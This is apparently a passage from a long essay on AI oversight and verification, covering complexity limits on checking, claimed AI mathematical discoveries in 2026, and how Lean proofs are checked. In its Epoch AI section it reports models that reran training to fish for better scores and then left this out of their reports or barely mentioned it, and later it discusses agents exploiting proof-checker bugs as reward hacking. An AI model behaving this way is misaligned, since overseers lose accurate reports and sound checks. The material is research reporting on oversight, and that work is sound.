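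Fortnow notes that resolving whether P equals NP may not settle which problems are hard in practice. P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow ever to use, and if the classes differ, existing programs may still handle the cases people care about. An overseer needs a check that is practical to run, and whether the answer was provably hard to find matters less.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, made a more basic objection on an online forum. Checking looks easy in NP, he argued, because NP is defined as a class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. For other problems, checking an answer can be harder than finding one. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no method can tell, for every possible program, whether it will stop. Paul Christiano, one of the researchers behind RLHF, replied that an overseer doesn't have to judge every possible program. An overseer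 who asks for a program that stops can reject one whose stopping depends on a deep question in logic and ask for another.

Christiano's reply seems right when the producer can find an answer that is easy to check, because the overseer then loses only some time by rejecting answers that are hard to check. His reply is less helpful when the only good answer available is one the overseer can't check.

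### Certifying that nothing is wrong

Showing that something has a flaw is often much easier than showing that it has none. A list of names can prove that Facebook has a group of 300 people who are all friends with each other, but nobody knows of a kind of short proof that would always show that no such group exists. Similarly, one input that crashes a program proves that it has a bug, but ruling out crashes by testing requires trying every input. A program that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3 × 10³⁸ inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 10²² years. Many safety claims are of this harder kind, such as the claim that a program has no security holes or that a model will never help with a certain crime.

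Interactive proofs and formal proofs can both establish some claims that something doesn't exist. Interactive proofs can do this because they work for every problem in PSPACE, which includes the "no" answers to NP questions. Both methods require a precise claim and a prover capable of producing the proof.

Some writers argue that mathematics rules out certifying safety altogether. They start from the problem of telling whether a program will stop. If a program H could do this for every program, someone could write a program D that runs H on D's own code and then does the opposite of what H predicts. H would be wrong about D, so no such H can exist. Rice's theorem of 1953 extends this result to every non-trivial property of what programs compute, which would include "never gives an unsafe output".

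Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, concludes that no algorithm can certify the safety of highly capable AI in a way that is infallible, complete and practical. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that, because real computers are finite, a checker could in principle go through every state of one fixed system, though this might take impossibly long. The paper also argues that a certificate for the current system needn't apply to whatever the system later turns itself into.

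These theorems limit a checker that has to give the right verdict on every program. An overseer can use a stricter rule. For example, if it accepts only programs that never call themselves and whose loops repeat a fixed number of times, every program it accepts will eventually stop, though it will also reject many harmless programs. Likewise, an overseer could forbid a system to change itself without a new certificate. Gumbau Mezquita rightly regards such restrictions as sacrifices of generality, and they might make a system much less useful. But they mean that undecidability alone doesn't make oversight impossible.

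### Premise: the tasks that matter are like this

Many everyday tasks are easier to check than to do. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, an essay on AI training, gives the examples of solving a Sudoku puzzle and building a website like Instagram. Engineers take years to build such a site, but a person can see fairly quickly that it works. That doesn't show that the site keeps its users' passwords safe, though. A company that hires a contractor to write part of an app can try the buttons in an afternoon, but it may not discover a security hole until somebody exploits it.

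Wentworth and Christiano also disagreed about cases like this. Wentworth argued that products such as keyboards and refrigerators may have flaws that buyers overlook, and that the properties we can easily check in an AI system won't include all the ones we need. Christiano answered that such flaws count against the claim that checking is easier than making only if designing a better product from scratch would be easier than noticing them. They were partly defending different claims, since checking a product can be easier than making it and still be too hard for an overseer who must rely on it.

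In the theory of interactive proofs, the prover has more computing power than the verifier. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) think that AI's advantage over people is likely to come at least as much from having learned facts about the universe that people haven't. They doubt that any physical computer will efficiently solve the worst cases of the hardest NP problems. So if AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, seems to solve such a problem, it has probably learned something about the proteins that occur in nature.

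Suppose a model trained on ten million medical records predicts that a particular patient will react badly to a drug. There may be no short argument for the prediction, because the evidence for it is spread across the records. A doctor could question the model at length and still not get a certificate (a short argument the doctor could check).

If somebody can check an answer, it doesn't matter how the model reached it. Anyone can check a Sudoku solution against the rules, even if it came from a lucky guess, and a laboratory can check a predicted protein shape by measuring the protein. A model's learned knowledge causes trouble mainly when the overseer has to act before anyone can check the answer.

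### Premise: someone can state the task precisely

Suppose an overseer asks for a program that sorts lists, then checks only that its output is in order. A program that always returns an empty list will pass. To describe sorting completely, the overseer only has to add that the output must contain exactly the same items as the input.

Few tasks are easy to describe precisely. *The Verification Horizon*, which is about training models to write code, argues that people's intentions are inherently underspecified and that every automatic check is only a stand-in for them. Even when people know what they want from a program, writing it down in a formal language can be as much work as writing the program. This is less of a problem in mathematics, where the statement of a theorem is usually much shorter than its proof, as with Fermat's Last Theorem, which can be stated in one line.

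An incomplete description still rules out some bad answers, and a developer can write it once and apply it to thousands of programs. People can also choose a good refrigerator without describing one, by comparing those on offer. But this kind of comparison relies on a human judge, and in the experiments by Wen and colleagues, training on such judgements taught models to make wrong answers more convincing.

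### Premise: the check survives a producer trying to pass it

A wrong pair of factors won't multiply to RSA-896, however persuasive the producer is. Interactive proofs have to meet the same standard, since their guarantee covers every prover, including one with unlimited computing power. Freivalds' test meets it too, as long as the producer can't predict the random numbers. In the small example above, a producer that knew the overseer would choose x = (1, 0) could put any numbers in the second column without being caught. A model in training could learn to do the same if the overseer kept reusing the same few choices of x.

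Checks that only approximate what people want are open to reward hacking. *The Verification Horizon* describes how optimisation widens the gap between what a check measures and what people want.

People can make mistakes even when the check itself is sound. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) analyses a person who questions a language model and sometimes gets a check wrong. In one example, a conference organiser wants to know whether a schedule has any conflicts. If the schedule has to meet 200 requirements and breaks one, checking a requirement at random has at least a 1 in 200 chance of exposing the problem, however persuasive the model is. More checks make a bad schedule less likely to pass, but each also gives the organiser another chance to reject a good one by mistake. In a calculation about matrix products, five small random checks met the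 targets for both kinds of error, while doing the multiplication directly with the same total effort did not. Zhang and colleagues assumed the figures for how demanding each task is, so the result shows that small checks can help, but not how often they would help real people.

A checker's mistakes can do more damage when a model learns from the verdicts. Lechner and colleagues studied this for debate, in which two AI systems argue before a judge. They constructed learning problems in which the best learner would make only d mistakes with a perfect judge, but k wrong verdicts force it to make a number proportional to d × k. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, each wrong label adds roughly one mistake in the long run. A judge who is accurate enough to review a model's finished work may therefore be too unreliable to train it.

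## Whether AI has found results that nobody knew

Anyone with a computer can check that a 135-digit number divides RSA-896, wherever the number came from. But we need to know where a result came from to tell whether a model discovered it. The answer might have come from an old paper, or the user might have put the main idea in the prompt. If models only returned what somebody had already published, an overseer with a good library could check everything they produced.

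### Four tests

A model's result counts as a discovery if it passes four tests:

1. It is correct.
2. It is absent from the published literature and from the model's training data.
3. It isn't trivial, meaning that a competent specialist couldn't have produced it in an afternoon.
4. The person who prompted the model didn't supply the main idea.

A result can pass three of these and fail the other. If you ask a model for the product of two random fifty-digit numbers, the answer will probably be correct, unpublished and the model's own work, but it will be trivial.

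The literature test is the hardest to apply. A single old paper can show that a result isn't new, but there is no short proof that no such paper exists, so people can report only that they searched and found none. Only the developer can search the training data, which may include unpublished drafts and conversations.

A new result can come from established methods. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, examine reviews of ten results that OpenAI announced in August 2026. One of the ten concerns the difficulty of computing the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square table of numbers. Three reviews found no confirmed error in the proofs but expressed reservations about how OpenAI described their originality. The general techniques were well established, but the constructions that made them work for the permanent were new.

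### The Erdős problems of October 2025

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom, also a mathematician, keeps a website that records which are still open. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president of OpenAI, announced on social media that GPT-5 had solved ten of the open ones. Weil deleted the post after Bloom replied that "open" on the site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had searched the literature and found papers that already contained the answers.

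The solutions were correct and not trivial, and the people who prompted GPT-5 hadn't supplied them. They failed only the literature test, because they were already in the literature. Finding them was still useful, since Bloom could update the site. Like any answer key, a list of open problems can contain errors, such as listing a problem as open when someone has solved it. This is more likely for obscure problems, because fewer people have looked for a solution.

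### Navier–Stokes and the dispute over credit

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each with a $1 million reward, is to determine whether a smooth flow can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that a smooth flow can blow up if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The problem's official wording allows such a force.

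The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that roughly 10,000 AI agents (copies of a model that work on a long task by themselves) worked on the problem at once for about 88 hours. Together they wrote around 130 billion tokens, the pieces of words that models read and write. A single agent would have needed about a century to work the same number of hours.

Hours before the announcement, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had posted about progress on related problems with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) explains that their work built on a research programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started. Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about the unpublished work. He had also been using OpenAI's coding tool. Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"*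 (September 2026) reports that OpenAI denies seeing the work and says that his prompts to the tool over the previous two months could not have influenced its model.

The dispute is about where the idea for the proof came from. A computer has checked the proof, and nobody seriously disputes that it is difficult. If OpenAI's agents used only the published programme of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, they built on earlier work as any mathematician does. If someone at OpenAI had heard that a particular approach was working, the agents still had to find the proof, but the company knew which approach to have them try, which is worth a lot when a search costs millions of dollars. If details of Buckmaster and Alpöge's method had reached the model, part of the result would fail the fourth test.

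OpenAI later credited Buckmaster and Alpöge with concurrent work on the related Euler equations and offered to recognise their priority in a joint announcement. The Next Web treats this offer as a sign that the company took the allegation seriously. The offer is weak evidence of that, because a company might make it just to end a damaging quarrel. Computational Complexity observes that mathematicians now use Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before they have written it up in full. A time-stamp can show who had a finished proof on a certain date, but not whose idea it was. An outside investigator would need OpenAI's training data, the agents' instructions and the staff's messages to settle that.

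### Ways to measure discovery

Researchers have tried several ways of testing whether models can discover things.

The most direct test is to give a model problems that nobody has solved. A correct answer to a famous open problem is strong evidence of a new result, because many people have tried to solve it and would have noticed a published solution. The weakness of this test is that the developer chooses which attempts to report. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* put the token cost of the company's August results at roughly $2,000, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) took to be the cost per result. Willison also noted that there was no news of how many other problems OpenAI had spent $2,000 on without solving.

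Sealed problems avoid this difficulty if every entrant must report on the whole set. In *First Proof*, a test from February 2026, eleven mathematicians published ten questions from their own research and kept their answers encrypted for a short time. The answers weren't in any training data, and experts knew enough to grade the attempts. But people had already solved all ten questions, so even a perfect score couldn't show that a model can do more than people can. The organisers also couldn't see how much help an entrant gave its model. Grading was hard too. According to Sienicki and Sienicki, OpenAI at first thought one of its attempts was likely to be correct, then reassessed it after criticism from experts and others. OpenAI said it looked forward to discussing "a more rigorous experiment and evaluation framework" with the organisers.

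A third approach tests a model on a finding published after its training data ends. Researchers give the model the question and compare its answer with the published one. They can score the answer, for example as the share of the human improvement that the model achieved, and other researchers can repeat the test. But each finding works as a test only for a short time, because the next generation of models will have been trained on the paper.

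Researchers can also give a model the question behind a paper that isn't public yet and ask the paper's authors to grade the paper the model writes. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, call this a shadow evaluation. These graders have spent months on the question, so they are hard to fool. But they may prefer their own approach, and they know an AI wrote the paper they are grading. The grading takes days, so Kirgis and colleagues could cover only two papers.

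Some companies have submitted AI-written papers to conferences, where reviewers don't know who wrote them. This removes the bias but makes the verdict much less reliable. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, has twice had two committees review the same papers. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them, and that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A company can also submit many papers and mention only the ones that were accepted.

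### From FunSearch to the Riemann hypothesis

Google DeepMind's FunSearch, published in December 2023, was an early system that used a language model to find something new in mathematics. People wrote a program with a gap in it and a formula for scoring the results. The language model proposed code for the gap, the computer ran and scored each proposal, and the best ones went back to the model as examples to improve on. The aim of the cap set problem is to choose as many points as possible from a grid with no three on a line. FunSearch found a set of 512 points in eight dimensions, where the previous record was 496.

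AlphaEvolve, its successor from May 2025, could rewrite whole programs. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the usual benchmark, which is Volker Strassen's 1969 method applied twice. It was not the first method to need only 48, because Shmuel Winograd had published one in 1968. But Winograd's method works only when the order of multiplication makes no difference, as with ordinary numbers. AlphaEvolve's method was new because it also works when the entries are themselves tables, so it can be applied repeatedly to multiply much larger tables.

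In both systems a person had to write a scoring program for each problem. The result OpenAI announced in May 2026 came from a general-purpose reasoning model without any special tools for the problem, according to the news site TensorFeed. In 1946 Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number grows only barely faster than n, more slowly than n^(1+δ) for any fixed δ above zero. The model found arrangements that exceed this limit. The mathematicians Tim Gowers and Will Sawin verified the proof, and Sawin showed that δ can be 0.014. Any fixed δ above zero is enough to refute the conjecture, but this one is small. Ignoring constants, n^0.014 doesn't reach 10 until n has more than 70 digits.

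In July Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found an attack on HAWK, a proposed US standard for digital signatures that had survived two years of expert review. The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys, as Anthropic explains in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026). The prompts that Willison quotes mostly encouraged the model, and one told it to look for hard findings and ignore "low hanging fruit".

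Two results in October overturned assumptions about how fast certain problems can be solved. The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, and the all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every pair of points in a network. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) reduced the exponents in their running times from 2 to 1.9992 and from 3 to 2.9995, respectively. For a list of a billion numbers, the first change would save less than 2% of the work, again ignoring constants. The results matter because researchers had used the old exponents to argue that many other problems could not be solved faster either.

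On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis made with Claude. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean and has no readable paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Three days later Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a faster way to find a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. A method known since 1995 has an expected running time proportional to the size of the network, but it relies on random choices, and the new method doesn't. Aaronson, writing in November, quotes the three as saying that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI".

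The amount of human help varied widely:

| Result (2026) | System | Time or cost | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distances, May | OpenAI general-purpose model | — | Gowers and Sawin checked the proof; Sawin sharpened the bound |
| Attack on HAWK, July | Claude Mythos Preview | 60 hours, about $100,000 | One researcher worked with the model |
| Navier–Stokes, September | Unreleased OpenAI model | 88 hours, about 10,000 agents, millions of dollars | Chose the problem; the origin of the approach is in dispute |
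| OpenAI's 372 problems, October | Unreleased OpenAI model | About 3 hours of ChatGPT Pro computing per result | Mostly wrote a single prompt |
| 3SUM and shortest paths, October | Unreleased Anthropic model | — | Two researchers simplified and strengthened the proof |
| Riemann hypothesis, November | Claude | Months | Alpöge guided the work repeatedly |
| Minimum spanning trees, November | GPT-6.2 Astra | — | Three researchers verified, simplified and clarified the result |

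The proofs of the Navier–Stokes result and the Riemann hypothesis, the two most famous problems on the list, took either an enormous amount of computing or months of an expert's time. The other results show that a model can sometimes find something important with little help, but how often is unclear because the number of failed attempts is unknown for most of them.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

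OpenAI's October release comes closest to showing how often such attempts succeed. On 6 October the company published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems in a public repository. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it published manuscripts on about 9% of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) adds that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. By that count, the model fully solved about 234 problems, or 6% of those it attempted.

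Some of the problems are very well known. The list in Fortnow (2026), *OpenAI Math Collection*, includes a proof that five colours aren't enough to colour the plane if any two points one unit apart must have different colours. Leech and colleagues count 90 that are on a list of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, though AI systems drew up that list. Only 21% of the results are counterexamples, so the model wasn't mainly looking for single cases that break a rule.

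The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. Leech and colleagues count another 14 that needed repairs, which they call normal in research mathematics. These numbers are a minimum, because people had read only a small part of the collection by then. According to the repository, some of the results without a Lean version "could have issues".

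Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) points out that none of the three withdrawn manuscripts had Lean code. About 45% of the 722 did. In about 38 of 290 cases, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, but OpenAI hadn't said that it did.

Outsiders have a harder time checking how much the people at OpenAI contributed. The company said that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). But it published the prompts for only ten of them, so nobody outside the company can check whether the prompts for the other 362 problems contained useful hints. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* presents the ten accompanying summaries of the model's reasoning as a step towards openness. Since the average result used only about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing, publishing the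 remaining prompts would presumably take little effort.

### Two tests of AI research

Models have done much worse at research on AI itself. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 could invent a training method as good as SDPO, which people had recently published. SDPO trains a model to learn from its own earlier mistakes. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access, and neither had seen the SDPO paper.

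GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement on a generous reading. It also made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% when Epoch AI compared the methods after similar amounts of time. Even this small gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods the model had access to. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance at all.

Once they stopped making progress, both models repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores, which made their results look better than they were. Training involves chance, so scores vary from run to run even when nothing has changed. If the variation follows a bell curve, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. Records of the models' reasoning show that both recognised that repeating runs this way would inflate their scores. Fable 5 wrote that it was repeating runs "purely to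 fish for better checkpoints", but it mentioned the repeats only in passing in its report, and GPT-5.6 Sol left them out of its report. An overseer who had only the reports would have thought that both methods worked.

Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, were probably trained on the SDPO paper, but neither matched its score. Astra, which came closest, built on a partial version of SDPO without naming the method. Owen and Bye conclude that models have trouble both coming up with ideas and carrying them out.

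Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents two less precise questions. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data reaching a certain kind of model no longer resembles what it was built for. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing for experiments. The original authors graded the finished papers on a scale from 1 to 6. The persona paper got a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

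The agents did the engineering well, searching the literature, fixing broken machines and running hundreds of experiments with almost no help. Their first hypotheses were also much like the original authors'. But they tested these on small, artificial datasets and dropped them as soon as a test failed. The agent on the persona question had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The agent on the other paper's question tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, the author who graded its work, called this a "proof by example".

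The agents could ask other AI systems to review their drafts, and Kirgis and colleagues found that these reviewers raised many of the same problems as the human experts did. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never reconsidered the basic design. The AI reviewers also listed the most serious flaws among many small ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. Across fifteen rounds of revision, an agent's own reviewer never recommended acceptance. Because there were only two papers and both were bad, it is unclear whether AI reviewers can recognise poor research or simply reject everything.

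### Why mathematics went better

Part of the difference comes from which attempts get counted. OpenAI published something on 9% of the problems it tried, and the other 91% get no attention. Kirgis and colleagues tried two questions and published both failures. If each attempt also had a 9% chance of success, both would fail about 82% of the time. The two rejections therefore can't show that AI research is harder for models than mathematics, and the reviewers' descriptions of what went wrong are more informative.

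The models also differed. OpenAI's October results came from an unreleased system that the company considers much stronger than its public ones, while Kirgis and colleagues used models that were on sale to the public in the summer. They repeated one test with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures, but that model is from the same generation. More recent evidence is mixed. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reports a November test in which five models had 12 hours for each of 25 machine-learning challenges and had to design their own experiments and measures of success. All five fell short of the target.

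The same month, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Models that can't run a research project can still speed up research if people choose the questions and the models do the engineering. Models are also good at improving results on a fixed measure. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes a system that made a piece of code used in AlphaFold, the protein-shape predictor, over 15% faster than the best human versions.

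A clear target helps but can't be the whole explanation, because the models in Epoch AI's test knew which score to raise and still failed. Trying an idea in that test took hours of computing, and the resulting score was partly luck. By contrast, the speed of a short piece of code can be measured in seconds, and the measurement hardly varies. Whether a step in a proof is correct doesn't depend on luck either.

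The models don't always need a proof checker while they work, either. More than half of the October manuscripts had no Lean code, and the unit-distance proof went to human readers. A written proof contains all the evidence for its conclusion, so a model can look for gaps by rereading it. But a model can't learn what a larger dataset would have shown by rereading the results of an experiment on a small one.

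In mathematics, people had also done more of the work before the models started. Each of the 4,000 problems came with a precise statement of what would count as a solution, and often with decades of partial results. The agents that studied personas had to decide what evidence would answer the question, and they did worst at this. The attack on HAWK lies between the two. Nobody knew what weakness to look for, or whether there was one, but cryptographers can test a proposed attack on smaller versions of a system.

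## Machine-checked proofs: what the computer verifies and what people must read

On 21 November 2026, a day after Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the maintainers of Lean and its main library declared it correct. They had no paper to read, and nobody could have read 17 million lines of code overnight. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that they relied on a short statement that experts had vetted and on several programs that each checked the whole proof.

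### How Lean checks a proof

A formal proof spells out every step, down to the basic rules of logic. Hales (2026) notes in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a person could in theory check one by hand, but that the number of steps makes a computer necessary in practice. Until recently, people had to write these proofs themselves. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took them about 20 work-years.

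Lean keeps the statement of a theorem separate from its proof. For the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even, the statement is a line of code meaning that for any a and b, if each is twice some whole number, then so is a + b. The proof is a small program that takes a and b, along with numbers m and n such that a = 2m and b = 2n, and returns the number m + n with a demonstration that a + b = 2(m + n). It counts as a proof because it returns the kind of result the statement requires for every possible input.

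The work happens in three stages:

1. An author, human or AI, writes the statement and then the proof, mostly in short commands such as "simplify this" or "treat each case separately".
2. Lean expands the commands into a complete proof, in which each step uses a definition, an axiom or an earlier theorem.
3. The kernel, a small program inside Lean, goes through the complete proof and accepts or rejects it.

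The design puts all the trust in the kernel. If a command has a bug, or an AI author tries to cheat, the result is a faulty proof, which the kernel should reject. A complete proof is therefore a certificate, no matter who produced it.

Every proof rests on axioms, statements that mathematicians accept without proof. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, and ordinary mathematics needs only three. One treats two statements as equal if each implies the other. Another, the axiom of choice, lets a proof pick an element from any collection that isn't empty. The third lets a proof treat different objects as equal once it has grouped them together, as a clock does with 1 and 13.

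Checking the list is useful because authors can add their own axioms. Someone who added the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom could then prove it in one line. Lean also accepts the placeholder "sorry" in place of any proof, though it gives a warning. Mathematicians use it to mark gaps they mean to fill later. An extra axiom or a "sorry" anywhere in a proof will show up in the list.

Most Lean proofs build on Mathlib, a shared library with nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions. People review everything that goes into it, so authors who use its definitions don't have to ask readers to trust new ones.

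### Four questions about a Lean proof

Kevin Buzzard is a mathematician at Imperial College London who in 2024 started a project to put a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. In a November 2026 post on the Xena blog, he sets out four questions to ask when someone announces that Lean has checked a theorem. In slightly different words, they are:

1. Does the Lean statement mean the same as the claim in ordinary language?
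2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement, and not another one that looks like it?
4. Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

Answering the first question takes somebody who knows both the mathematics and Lean. Computers can answer the others, though not always cheaply.

Compiling a proof means having Lean process every file, which requires a powerful computer when the proof is very large. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how Claude wrote a Lean proof of the theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines, and when Buzzard tried to compile it, his computer quickly ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 GB of memory. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude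 did it* reports that the proof took nearly twenty times as long to compile on that machine as Mathlib. Buzzard therefore relied on a machine from the company whose claim he was checking, but the code is public, so anyone else with enough memory can repeat the test.

Buzzard also kept the code in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer, because Lean code can run other programs while it compiles and could in theory delete files.

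The third question arises because authors can change Lean's notation and write programs that generate code, so a file can contain a line that looks like Mathlib's version of a theorem but means something else. To prevent this, somebody other than the author writes a short file with the correct statement and a "sorry" where the proof would go. A tool called comparator then checks that the submitted theorem matches that statement exactly. *Formalizing Carleson's Theorem in Lean* (2026), about a central result on adding up waves, describes this check as robust even against malicious code.

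### The Riemann hypothesis proof

The first question was easy to answer for the Riemann hypothesis, because Mathlib already contained a statement of it. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which turns one complex number into another. In Mathlib's version, if the function is 0 at a number s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even number, then the real part of s is 1/2. The zeta function has no proper value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one there and the statement excludes that point.

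Alpöge's proof consists of 175,187 files. Dozens of people compiled them without errors and got identical copies of the complete proof. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof uses only the three standard axioms. Comparator and a second, independent tool confirmed that the final theorem is exactly Mathlib's.

For the fourth question, people ran several checkers on an exported copy of the proof. The copy, about 62 GB, is a plain file, so it can't run any code. Nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust, accepted it after 28 minutes on a machine running 80 tasks at once. A newer checker, con-leche, took just over three minutes with 64 tasks. Another, lean4lean, checked the compiled modules. It accepted all but five at first, and the rest after Sutherland raised a limit on the number of steps. Older versions of con-leche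 and its sister program con-ron gave no result because they didn't support one kind of definition the proof uses. Lean's own kernel also accepted the proof.

Anyone whose computer has about 100 GB of memory can download the file and repeat the checks without compiling anything. By comparison, after Andrew Wiles presented his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, several mathematicians reviewed it for two months before one of them asked the question that exposed a serious gap.

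### The kernel bug of July 2026

The Collatz conjecture is that you always reach 1 if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly apply one rule: halve the number if it is even, and otherwise triple it and add 1. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof", made with AI assistance and containing no "sorry". The proof was wrong, but the kernel and a week-old version of nanoda both accepted it.

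Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean and leads its development, explains the bug in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026). Authors can define new kinds of data in Lean, such as lists and trees. When one such definition appeared inside another, the kernel built a simplified version that left out any unused parts, and it never checked those parts. An author could hide a nonsensical expression there and use it to prove a contradiction, from which any statement follows. Ordinary Lean code couldn't do this because an earlier stage catches the mistake, but a program that sends definitions straight to the kernel could. The release notes from Lean (2026) add that the trick worked even when people used comparator.

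Nanoda had a different bug instead, which its developer had fixed the week before. Kumar's proof was built so that the old version of nanoda would accept the expression the kernel ignored. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of the nanoda bug. De Moura's team released a fix for the kernel bug an hour after somebody reported it.

Lawrence Paulson, who has worked for decades on a rival proof assistant called Isabelle, argues in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that Lean's kernel is too big. Isabelle and similar systems start from a few simple principles and derive features such as lists and recursion from them, so a mistake in those features can't produce a contradiction. Lean builds these features into the kernel. Paulson also knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own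 kernel had missed.

De Moura's postmortem, published two days later, partly answers this. An AI system for cybersecurity at OpenAI had searched Lean's kernel and found several more mistakes, all of which nanoda caught. These mistakes came from a deliberate search rather than from false theorems that anyone had believed, so Paulson's point about the historical record may still hold. But they show that a second checker can catch what the first misses.

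How much a second checker adds depends on who writes the proofs and whether the checkers share code. If two checkers each miss one faulty proof in a hundred, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss one in ten thousand. That calculation fails if an author looks for a proof that fools both, as the Collatz disproof did, or if one checker's code derives from the other's. Lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel because its developer had carried over that part of the design.

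### Checkers with their own proofs

Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, explains in *Riemann con leche* (2026) why he decided to build a better proof checker. AI models had become very good at finding bugs, and an AI agent that had to prove something difficult might find it easier to exploit a bug in the checker than to write the proof, which would be reward hacking. Breitner hasn't yet seen an agent try this without being told to.

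The result was con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof that it can't accept a contradiction. Claude wrote the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof translates everything in Lean into sets, which most mathematicians take as the foundation of their subject, and shows that whatever con-leche accepts is true of those sets. De Moura (2026) points out in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that the proof rules out programming mistakes like the one in July. Con-leche also checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds, using fewer computer instructions than the official kernel.

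Con-leche's proof still assumes that set theory is free of contradictions, which hardly any mathematician doubts. The check is also circular, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof, but a bug in that kernel would matter only if the proof happened to rely on it. De Moura is more concerned about the compiler, which turns con-leche's code into a program that a computer can run. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, which has a different compiler, and then to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same method. Both programs would accept a faulty proof only if it triggered the same mistake in both compilers.

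When several current checkers accept a theorem, a kernel bug seems unlikely to be the reason. The size of proof libraries may become the bigger problem. One Lean project already has more than 50 million lines, and people are proposing libraries of over a billion. De Moura says the current way of running outside checkers won't work at that scale, and his team is developing a method that checks only what has changed.

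### Statements that mean something else

No kernel can check whether the statement is the one people care about. Buzzard gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and both sides are 0 when a = b = c = 0 and n = 3. Fermat's theorem is about positive whole numbers only.

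This mistake is fairly harmless for someone trying to prove the theorem, since a false statement has no proof. It is more dangerous if the task is to prove or disprove a conjecture, because a model could "disprove" Fermat's theorem with a solution that includes zero. For proofs, the dangerous misstatements are those that turn a hard claim into an easy true one.

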